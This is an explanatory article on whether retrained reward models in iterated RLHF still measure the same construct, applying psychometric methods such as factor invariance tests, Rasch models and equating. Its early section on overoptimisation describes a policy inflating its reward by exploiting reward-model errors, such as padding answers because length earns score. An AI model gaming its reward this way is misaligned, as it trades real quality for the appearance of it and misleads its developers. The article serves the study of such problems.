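# Whether a retrained reward model still measures the same thing: invariance testing and score equating across rounds of preference learning

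## What does a reward model measure, and why is it retrained?

A reward model assigns a number to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train a language model, known as the policy, to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from AI feedback when another model supplies the judgements. Many developers repeat the procedure in rounds. In each new round, they collect judgements of the latest policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. After several rounds, a developer has a series of reward models, each trained on different judgements of different text, and their scores may not mean the same thing. Psychologists and educational testers face similar measurement questions when they ask whether a questionnaire measures the same attribute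 on two occasions, or whether scores from two forms of an exam are interchangeable.

### The loop

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides a round into three steps: collecting preferences, training the reward model, and optimising the policy. Before this, the language model usually goes through a supervised stage, where it learns to imitate example answers.

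In *Lecture 2* of a course on how developers adapt language models after their initial training, Lambert gives a prompt that we can follow through all three steps: "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics. An annotator prefers A. The developer stores the prompt, both responses and the choice, and collects many more such records.

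In the second step the developer fits a reward model to these records. The usual design is a language model with one added layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The annotator supplied a choice and no number, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward r, then

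P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, and 1/1.223 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that A wins about 82 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would yield the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. That penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picks A and 1.70 if the annotator picks B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options. It adds that the fitted function approximates human preferences and not the true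 reward, which nobody observes.

In the third step, the policy answers the sky prompt and many others, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. During training, answers like A largely replace vague answers like B.

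In the second round, suppose the updated policy writes two new answers to the same prompt, and both name Rayleigh scattering. One is sixty words long and includes the formula for scattering strength; the other is short and plain. The earlier choice between A and B gives little guidance about which of these is better, so an annotator compares them, and the developer trains a second reward model. In the procedure of Wolf and colleagues, this second model starts from the same base network as the first did, with a randomly initialised output layer, and the training formula does not use the first model's scores.

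### Why developers retrain

A reward model is retrained mainly because training the policy changes the text it has to score. The first reward model learns from pairs written by the starting policy. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that differ from those pairs, so the reward model must extrapolate. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes the resulting errors to feedback that covers a very small part of the possible inputs and a neural network that generalises to the rest, sometimes wrongly.

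Such errors matter more than random ones would, because the policy is trained to find high-scoring responses, which include those the reward model overrates as well as good ones. If the better answers in the first batch also tended to be longer, the reward model may have learned to credit length. The policy can then raise its score by writing sixty words where twenty would do, although no annotator has judged whether the extra words help. Overoptimisation occurs when this goes so far that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows this process but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. New comparisons of the current policy's outputs address those errors by adding those outputs to the reward model's training data. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between the reward model and the simulated annotators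 narrowed over successive rounds, with smaller gains after the third.

Developers also retrain because what they want has changed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a social chat system at Meta whose annotation questions changed with user feedback, new features and newly observed failures. Annotators' preferences also drift, both during labelling and after it, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of the same course. Developers who rewrite the questions want a new standard, unlike those who retrain to apply the old standard to new outputs.

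Repeated rounds of preference learning quickly became normal. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT used a single pass in 2022, while Meta's Llama 2 used several rounds in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3 used six rounds in 2024, and its reward model only filtered candidate responses.

### Reward models beside other sources of reward

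By 2026 a trained reward model is one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final answer matches a known solution or whether the code passes its tests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the check can be hard to write even in mathematics, because a proof has many correct forms.

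For open-ended tasks, a developer can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge. Many judges compare two responses, but *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that a relative verdict is awkward as a training reward because each response needs its own score. Rubrics are a common remedy. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs, an idea they derive from educational measurement. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has strict items, such as exactly five distinct artefacts, and softer ones, such as clear organisation. A judge assesses each item, and a formula combines the results into one number. This method depends strongly on the quality of the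 judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The generative model reasons in text, guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so judging and answering improve together. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, trained Bradley-Terry reward models with 70 billion parameters for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, across fifteen versions of the system. Lambert describes AI feedback as now the default source of preference judgements, at under a cent per comparison against one to ten dollars for a human one, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

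All of these alternatives, except perhaps a fixed test suite, still raise the question of whether scores from different rounds are comparable. Upgrading the judge model or rewriting a rubric changes the source of the scores, just as retraining a reward model does. In DeepSeek's setup, the judge changes whenever the policy does.

### The reward model as a measuring instrument

In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, an instrument is a procedure that turns observations into scores, and a construct is the attribute it is meant to measure. Helpfulness is a construct that people don't observe directly but infer from things they can observe. An indicator is an observed score that serves as partial evidence of a construct. The 2.0 that the reward model gave to response A is an indicator of A's helpfulness. An annotator's rating of A on a five-point scale and a judge's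 verdict on whether A names the right physical mechanism would also be indicators, and each of the three can be wrong in a different way.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of instruments that record the apparent preferences of AI systems, defines construct validity as whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. It argues that no instrument can settle this alone, because the check needs at least one other instrument. The same applies to reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula contains choices and scores but no term for helpfulness. According to Lambert, the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface the annotator used. A reward model therefore measures whatever mixture of features predicted the choices in its training data.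 The claim that this mixture amounts to helpfulness is a hypothesis that needs testing again after each retraining.

A reward model whose scores are used within one round and then discarded is a training tool and doesn't need to measure anything. Nie and colleagues treat theirs roughly this way, as a local and temporary guide to user engagement, and test the finished chat models in controlled experiments on real users. Measurement does matter when a developer plots average reward across rounds, carries a cut-off from one round to the next, or combines an old reward model with a new one, because each of these treats two scores as readings on the same scale.

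### Three causes of a higher average reward

Suppose the policy's responses at the end of the first round average a reward of 1.0 under the first reward model, and its responses at the end of the second round average 2.0 under the second model. At least three events could cause this rise, alone or together.

A higher average score after retraining may mean that the responses are better, that the scale has shifted, or that the score now responds to something else, which is construct drift. If only the scale has shifted, the second reward model might add a point to every score or spread its scores more widely, but it ranks responses exactly as the first did. These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first reward model measures quality perfectly, and the first policy's responses average 30 words and a quality of 1. Under construct drift, the second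 reward model adds 0.05 for every word above 30 and subtracts 0.05 for every word below. The second policy has learned to write 50 words on average, so its mean score rises to 2 while its mean quality stays at 1.

| What happened | Old responses, old model | Old responses, new model | New responses, old model | New responses, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses improved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
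| Scale shifted by one point | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Length now earns reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A developer who looks only at the first and last columns sees a rise from 1 to 2 in every row. Rescoring the old responses with the new model reveals the shifted scale, but it does not distinguish real improvement from the new reward for length. In this simplified example, the old model's scores for the new responses would separate the two. In practice, those scores are the least trustworthy, because the old model was retrained for being unreliable on new outputs. The averages also hide changes to individual responses. Where the new model rewards length, scores for long answers in the old set rise and scores for short ones fall, so the changes cancel out in the average.

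Construct drift, a change in what the reward model measures, can be an improvement. If the first reward model rewarded length and the second does not, the second is the better instrument, and the average reward may fall even though the policy has improved. Comparing average rewards across the two models is therefore unreliable whether the drift made the reward model better or worse.

The same ambiguity affects thresholds. If a developer kept responses scoring above 1.5 in the first round and applies the same cut-off after scores shift up by one point, it now accepts responses that would earlier have scored 0.6. Choosing the best response to each prompt is safer than choosing the best responses across all prompts, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change their order but can change how they rank against responses to other prompts. Lambert illustrates the two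 methods with five prompts and four responses to each. The five highest scores overall include none for the fifth prompt, whose responses score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. If a retrained model added 0.3 to those four scores and changed nothing else, the order within each prompt would stay the same, but the fifth prompt would supply two of the top five. Nie and colleagues use reward scores to estimate how difficult a prompt is when they select training data, and there too a change in the reward model could be mistaken for a change in the prompts.

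When a developer combines old and new reward models, differences in scale affect training directly, because the developer trains on the combined score. Wolf and colleagues consider averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score as a precaution, and averaging the networks' parameters. If the second model spreads its scores five times as widely as the first, the mean mostly follows the second. If the second model's scores all lie above the first's, the lowest score is always the first's, and the newer model has no influence. Putting the models on a common scale beforehand would fix both problems, but would not resolve a disagreement about what deserves reward. A developer can avoid the scale problem by pooling the comparisons from every round and training one reward model on them, since a choice between two responses has no scale. But pooling assumes that the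 choices reflect a single standard. If first-round annotators favoured full answers and fourth-round annotators favoured brief ones, the fitted score will be a compromise that may match neither group's judgement.

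## What plays the part of the test taker, the item and the wave?

Psychometric tools assume that people answer items on one or more occasions. If 500 students fill in a ten-question anxiety survey in September and again in May, the students are the test takers, the questions are the items, and each occasion is a wave. In iterated preference learning, a wave corresponds to a round, but the test takers could be responses, policies or annotators. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe every AI evaluation as a table with subjects in the rows, items in the columns and results in the cells, and they call the choice of subject the key design decision. Four choices are useful for successive reward models, and each suits a different question.

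| Test taker or case | Item or indicator | Role of the reward model | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response | A score for one attribute | Source of the scores | Does the score reflect the same construct? | Factor model with invariance tests |
| A fixed text | A rating of the text | Rater | Has the scoring become harsher? | Many-facet Rasch model |
| A policy | A prompt | Scoring key | Has the policy improved? | Item response theory and equating |
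| An annotator | A pair of responses | Trained on the choices | Do annotators apply the same standard? | Differential item functioning |

### Responses as cases

The closest parallel to the survey treats each response as a case and its scores for attributes such as correctness and clarity as indicators. Psychologists would analyse such data with a factor model, which explains the correlations among indicators by a construct they share. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the relation between one indicator X and the construct ξ as

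X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the intercept, λ is the loading and ε is error. Suppose the construct is helpfulness, and the clarity score has a loading of 0.8. If one response is a unit more helpful than another, its clarity score will be 0.8 higher on average. If the loading fell to 0.2 after retraining, the clarity score would carry much less information about helpfulness, even if its average stayed the same.

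Measurement invariance holds when cases at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, regardless of group. Here the groups are rounds. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) divides the usual test into three steps, which check whether the groups share the same factor structure (configural invariance), loadings (metric invariance) and intercepts (scalar invariance). This test is the most direct way to find out whether a retrained reward model still measures the same construct.

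A stored response never changes, unlike a student, who may become more anxious between September and May. If a developer scores the same responses with both reward models, any difference therefore comes from the scoring.

### The reward model as a rater

Exam boards often have several examiners mark the same essays, and some examiners are harsher than others. A reward model can take the examiner's place, with each round's model as a new examiner. The standard method is the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of a text from the severity of whoever marks it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model to human and AI ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

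log [P(mark c + 1) / P(mark c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension being rated, and τ is the difficulty of the step from mark c to the next mark up. Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0.5 and τ is 0. If a rater of severity 0 gives one of these two marks, it is the higher one 73% of the time. For a rater of severity 1, the figure is 50%.

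Models that perform similarly on other measures can differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet every judge's scores had a correlation with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity changed in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one, by up to 133 points.

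The method has two limits for reward models. It requires marks in ordered categories, so a developer must sort continuous rewards into bands or use a linear model with the same parts. It also assumes that all raters separate good texts from bad ones equally sharply. Sunkavalli found that this assumption can fail. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher, relative to human raters, on the better essays than on the weaker ones. A single severity value can't describe such a rater or a reward model that has begun to reward length.

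### Policies as test takers

A developer who wants to know whether the policy has improved can treat each version of the policy as a test taker, each prompt as an item and the reward model as the scoring key. Item response theory, the main modern theory of test scores, estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In the Rasch model, its simplest form, the chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty.

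Truong and colleagues also show why following ability across versions helps. On a safety benchmark, the estimated ability of GPT-3.5 rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November update. Anyone who had tested only the June version would have missed the decline. They add that developers routinely release new versions without calibrating them against the old ones.

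Such a comparison needs a fixed answer key. If an exam board rewrites the key between two years, a higher pass rate may reflect easier marking. Retraining a reward model raises the same problem, though equating can help if both rounds share some prompts and responses. There are also very few test takers. Llama 3's six rounds would supply about six policies, far too few to estimate the difficulty of thousands of prompts in the usual way. Drawing many responses from each policy would not solve this, because they would only show the variation within that policy. Sühr and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed whether a language model should count as an individual or as a population.

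The reward model can also be the test taker. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, gives each one a prompt with two responses, and the model passes the item if it scores the preferred response higher. Truong and Koyejo list results for 149 reward models on 2,985 such items. With such data, a developer could check whether later reward models fail particular pairs more often than earlier ones with the same overall accuracy. But the stored choices are still the answer key, so a reward model retrained to a deliberately different standard would lose marks for following it.

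### Annotators as respondents

In the fourth arrangement, each annotator is a test taker and each pair of responses is an item. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three annotators who read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Their disagreements look like differences in taste, but the annotators are answering different questions. Asking each annotator the same question twice wouldn't reveal this, because a person can apply an unintended standard consistently. Tests for differential item functioning might reveal it, because they detect pairs on which two groups choose differently although the groups agree on the construct overall. If the groups are the annotators of two rounds, the same tests can show whether the standard has changed.

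Preference datasets rarely suit this analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it needs annotator data and several items for each construct. Comparing rounds also requires pairs that appear in both. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models standard practice as having a randomly drawn annotator judge each pair, with the learning algorithm not receiving the annotator's identity. Under that model, a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair would be almost empty.

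Some statistical models represent individual annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a parameter to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator's commitment to the task. If that parameter multiplies the difference in reward between two responses, then at a difference of 1.5, a fully committed annotator, whose parameter is 1, has an 82% chance of choosing the better response, and one whose parameter is 0.2 has a 57% chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends that developers choose annotators and pairs together, because the value of a comparison depends on who labels it.

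Annotators' ordinary inconsistency also provides a baseline for judging changes between rounds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that about a third of choices could reverse between rounds without any change in the annotators' standard.

### One reward score is one indicator

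Factor models need several indicators, but an ordinary reward model supplies only one, its score. Running it again doesn't help, because it normally gives the same text the same score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids a similar difficulty by repeatedly sampling answers from language models, but a scalar reward model has no answers to sample.

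The shortage follows from counting. If the variance of the construct is fixed at 1 and the errors of different indicators are assumed to be unrelated, each indicator adds two unknowns, a loading and an error variance. The data supply one variance per indicator and one covariance per pair.

| Indicators | Variances and covariances | Unknowns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No unique solution |
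| 2 | 3 | 4 | No unique solution |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Unique solution, but no test |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | Unique solution and a test |

Including the means doesn't change the result, since each indicator adds one observed mean and one intercept to estimate. With three indicators, the covariance of any two equals the product of their loadings. If the covariances are 0.48 for indicators 1 and 2, 0.40 for 1 and 3, and 0.30 for 2 and 3, the square of the first loading is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The other two are 0.6 and 0.5. These loadings reproduce the data exactly, so the fit can't show whether the model is wrong. A fourth indicator adds predictions that can fail. For example, the covariance of 1 and 2 multiplied by that of 3 and 4 must equal the covariance of 1 and 3 multiplied by that of 2 and 4.

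Four successive reward models that score the same responses would also provide four indicators. But they often share a base network and some training data, so their errors are probably related. If all four overrate long answers, the factor model will treat that shared error as part of the construct.

### Where more indicators could come from

One source is a reward model with several outputs, or heads, each trained to predict ratings of one attribute. HelpSteer, a public dataset, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To use such heads across rounds, a developer must assume that annotators understood each attribute the same way each round. The heads also share most of a network, so one fault can affect them all.

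The factor model also assumes, less obviously, that the construct causes the attribute scores. Sühr and colleagues call this a reflective model and contrast it with a formative one, in which the attributes make up the construct. Anxiety plausibly causes both poor sleep and a racing heart, so the two should occur together. Helpfulness may instead be a weighted sum of correctness, clarity and brevity. A correct answer needn't be brief, so these scores may be uncorrelated, and a one-factor model could fit poorly even if every score is accurate.

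Developers can also look inside an existing reward model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the network's internal representation. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark that uses probes for six dimensions of preference: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze the reward model, take the representation from which it computes its reward, and train a classifier on human labels for each dimension. The easy version has two labels per dimension, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

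GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy among the main models tested, with 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model reached 75.2% and 62.0%. No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. For instance, RM-Gemma-2B scored 71.7% on easy helpfulness, compared with 71.1% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only 54.5% on harmlessness, where GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9%.

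Huo and colleagues then trained ten more reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. On every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But both could have risen because some reward models had more data or a larger base network. In another experiment, they skipped training updates for responses whose representations were far from the typical ones for all six dimensions. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%. The representations therefore seem to contain information about when a reward is reliable.

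MRMBench accuracies are still poor substitutes for loadings. A probe learns its own weights, so it can detect verbosity in a representation even if the reward ignores verbosity. Some of the accuracies may also reflect uneven labels. Five reward models of different sizes all scored exactly 90.9% on easy complexity, as they would if each probe gave nearly every response the same label. Retraining also changes the representation, so the developer must usually fit new probes, and the indicators then change along with the reward model.

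Rubric items are easier to keep fixed. A judge model can mark each response for factual accuracy, organisation and so on, and each mark is an indicator. This works only if the same items apply to many prompts, which rules out rubrics written for a single request. It also assumes that the judge assesses each item separately. Raters often let a general impression influence every mark, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained among five essay sub-scores after the Rasch model accounted for quality and severity. When six cheaper judges gave each sub-score in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so separate calls reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

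A developer can also edit responses in one attribute at a time and record how the reward changes. In the earlier example of construct drift, the second reward model added 0.05 per word, so twenty words of padding would raise its score by 1.0 and leave the first model's score unchanged. Sühr and colleagues consider it an advantage of machine learning over psychology that researchers can change the input and observe the effect directly. The method assumes that the edit changes nothing else, which is hard to guarantee because padding, for example, may also make an answer less clear. It shows what causes the reward to change, whereas a factor model estimates whether several scores share a common source.

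### Is a new version a matter of invariance or stability?

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons between model versions need invariance tests. Sühr and colleagues argue that any valid comparison between populations requires invariance, and that it can't be assumed even between two language models. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on law would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had increased.

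Their experiment compares people with a model, not two versions of a model. They gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and examined an item about being inventive. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in human answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) requires invariance for comparisons between people and models, and for claims that different models have different levels of a construct. Lin places comparisons between versions of one model under reliability and stability, which researchers check by repeating the measurement. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) similarly treats drift after an update as a matter of reliability, and consistency across models as a matter of invariance. However, a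 note to one of Lin's tables adds that invariance may be needed if researchers interpret a difference between versions as a difference in the construct.

That note removes much of the disagreement, since the evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. In the earlier example of a one-point shift in scale, the old and new scores correlate perfectly, so they would pass a stability check based on correlation even though scalar invariance fails.

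Lin and Sühr and colleagues mainly discuss language models as the subjects of measurement, whereas a reward model is usually the instrument. The closest case in Lin's workflow is a language model that researchers use as a tool, for example to classify text. Lin asks for evidence that the tool is accurate and, if researchers use it repeatedly, reliable, but not for evidence of invariance. Leaving out invariance is reasonable for a reward model that only ranks responses within a round. But a developer who cites a higher average reward as evidence that the policy has become more helpful is making a claim about a construct, and needs evidence of scalar invariance or a conversion between the two scales.

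## How do psychologists test whether a scale measures the same thing at two times?

To test whether a scale measures the same thing on two occasions, psychologists fit a series of factor models to the answers from both. Each model holds more of the scale's properties equal across the two occasions than the one before, and researchers check whether it still fits the data. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to the statistician Karl Jöreskog, who in 1971 extended factor analysis to several groups at once.

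Suppose the 500 students in the earlier anxiety survey answer just three questions in September and May, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions concern tension, worry and trouble sleeping. With subscripts for item j and wave t, the factor model is

Xⱼₜ = αⱼₜ + λⱼₜξₜ + εⱼₜ

where the symbols mean the same as before and ξₜ is a student's anxiety at that wave. Anxiety has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Here, September's anxiety has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

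### One item shifts and the construct does not

In this invented survey, builders begin working outside the students' residence in April, starting at six each morning. The students are no more anxious in May than they were in September, but they sleep worse.

| Item | Loading | Intercept in September | Intercept in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Worry | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trouble sleeping | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
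| Average of the three | | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Because mean anxiety is 0 in both months, the average answer to each item equals its intercept. One intercept has risen by 0.6, so the average score on the scale rises by 0.6/3 = 0.2. A real increase in anxiety of 0.25 would also have raised the average score by 0.2, but it would have raised all three items, by 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, in proportion to their loadings. Psychologists can therefore tell the two cases apart by comparing the changes in individual items, but not from the scale score alone.

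The psychometrician William Meredith gave the general definition of invariance in 1993: at the same level of the construct, scores have the same distribution at every wave. In symbols,

P(X | ξ, wave) = P(X | ξ)

The sleep item breaks this rule because a student with anxiety of 0 has an expected answer of 1.8 in September and 2.4 in May. The definition doesn't require equal average scores, so a scale can be perfectly invariant even if the students' anxiety doubles. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) calls the full definition too restrictive and hard to evaluate with data, which is why researchers test narrower conditions one at a time.

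### The four steps

| Step | Equal at both waves | Degrees of freedom in the example | What passing permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The assignment of items to constructs | 5 | No numerical comparison |
| Metric | Also the loadings | 7 | Comparing covariances and regression slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | 9 | Comparing means |
| Strict | Also the error variances | 12 | Nothing more about means |

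A model's degrees of freedom count the ways in which the data can contradict it. Three items at two waves give 6 means, 6 variances and 15 covariances, or 27 observed quantities. The configural model has 22 unknowns: six loadings, six intercepts, six error variances, the correlation between anxiety in September and in May, and three covariances between errors. That leaves five degrees of freedom. A single wave with three items would leave none, but with two waves the model also has to predict relationships across time, such as how tension in September relates to worry in May.

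If the configural model fails, the items don't group together in the same way on the two occasions. Perhaps trouble sleeping is no longer closely related to the other two items, so one construct can't account for all three. Comparing averages then makes little sense. Passing this step shows only that the same items group together in both waves.

The metric step tests whether each item's loading, the amount its answer changes per unit of anxiety, is the same at both waves. If the noise kept everyone awake regardless of anxiety, the sleep item's loading might fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and the step would fail. When the loadings are equal, Leitgöb and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare across waves how anxiety relates to other variables, such as exam marks. That comparison also assumes that the other variable relates to the items only through anxiety. If poor sleep directly lowers marks,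 the sleep item will correlate with marks for a reason unrelated to anxiety, even when the loadings are equal.

Because of the building work, the scale fails at the scalar step. If loadings and intercepts are equal at both times, a change in mean anxiety must shift the item means by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 times its size, and no such change can produce the observed shifts of 0, 0 and 0.6. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* (Koch, Schultze and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers set up this step for repeated measurements. They hold each item's loading and intercept equal across occasions, fix the construct's mean at zero on the first occasion, and estimate its later means freely, so that the later means represent change since the first occasion.

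Few applied researchers test strict invariance, since unequal error variances don't bias a comparison of group means. But they do affect decisions about individuals. For example, a counselling service might contact every student who scores above 3.0. If a student's expected score is 2.0 and the errors are normally distributed, the service contacts that student about 2% of the time when the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5, and about 16% of the time when it is 1.0. Meredith concluded from cases like this that comparisons between individuals need strict invariance.

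Sočan shows that even strict invariance isn't enough when the comparison starts from observed scores. Two people from different groups who have the same total score can differ in their expected level of the construct by

κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C

where κ is how far the second group's mean on the construct lies above the first's, ω₁ and ω₂ are the shares of score variance that the construct explains in each group, and C is the distance of the shared score from the first group's average, in units of the construct. Sočan applied the formula to a ten-item resilience scale that had passed the scalar step. More educated respondents had a mean 0.342 higher, and the shares were 0.788 for them and 0.840 for the less educated. At the less educated group's average score, C is 0, so a more educated person with that score has an expected resilience 0.342 × 0.212 = 0.07 standard deviations higher. That is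 a small difference, but it grows when scores are noisier or the groups are further apart.

### What changes when the same people answer twice

When the same people answer a scale twice, their errors on an item can correlate across waves. For example, some students may sleep badly in both months because of asthma, whatever their level of anxiety, so the errors on the sleep item will correlate. This problem doesn't arise between two separate groups, where one person's answers tell researchers nothing about another's. The configural model above therefore has three covariances between errors, one for each item. If researchers leave them out, the model can fit poorly, or the extra similarity can be counted as anxiety, which makes anxiety look more stable than it is. The basic longitudinal model that Koch and colleagues describe leaves them out because it assumes that all the errors are uncorrelated.

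Respondents can also change their own standards between tests. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, cite a study of soldiers who completed a post-traumatic stress questionnaire before and after serving in Afghanistan or Iraq. The point at which soldiers moved from one answer category to the next was unstable. The researchers concluded that comparing stress before and after deployment was virtually impossible, and recommended treating the two sets of scores as measures of separate constructs.

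When answers fall into a few ordered categories, the model uses thresholds instead of intercepts. It assumes a continuous response behind each answer, and the thresholds are the points that divide this response into categories, so a five-point item has four. Suppose the continuous response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold between "sometimes" and "often" drops from 1.0 to 0.5. The share of people answering "often" or higher then rises from 16% to 31%, with no change in what they feel. For such items, the scalar step tests whether the thresholds are equal at both times.

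### Deciding whether a step has passed

Adding constraints nearly always worsens the fit, so researchers need a rule for how much worse is too much. The oldest rule uses the chi-square statistic, which measures the gap between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If the extra constraints are true, the increase in this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per added constraint. The metric and scalar steps in the anxiety example each add two constraints, so an increase above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

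This rule is flawed because chi-square grows with sample size. It is roughly the number of people multiplied by the size of the misfit. The same misfit of 0.01 increases chi-square by about 2 with 200 people, which is unremarkable, and by about 20 with 2,000 people, which would occur by chance fewer than once in 10,000 surveys.

Most researchers therefore also look at indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model's misfit against that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom and the N people in the sample:

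CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The subscript 0 marks the baseline model. Suppose that in another survey of 500 people, the baseline's chi-square exceeds its degrees of freedom by 1,000. The metric model has a chi-square of 18 on 7 degrees of freedom, and the scalar model has 40 on 9. The CFI falls from 0.989 for the metric model to 0.969 for the scalar model, and the RMSEA rises from 0.056 to 0.083.

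By convention, the CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015, so this scale fails the scalar step on both. The CFI limit comes from simulations that Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold published in 2002. *Factor structure of mood over time frames and circumstances of measurement* recounts that they had observed that the chi-square test can reject invariance even when the constraints barely worsen the fit. Fang Fang Chen's 2007 simulations supported the same CFI limit and added the RMSEA limit. Both are rules of thumb that worked for particular simulated models. Neither limit gives the maximum error in the comparison of means, which researchers usually want to know.

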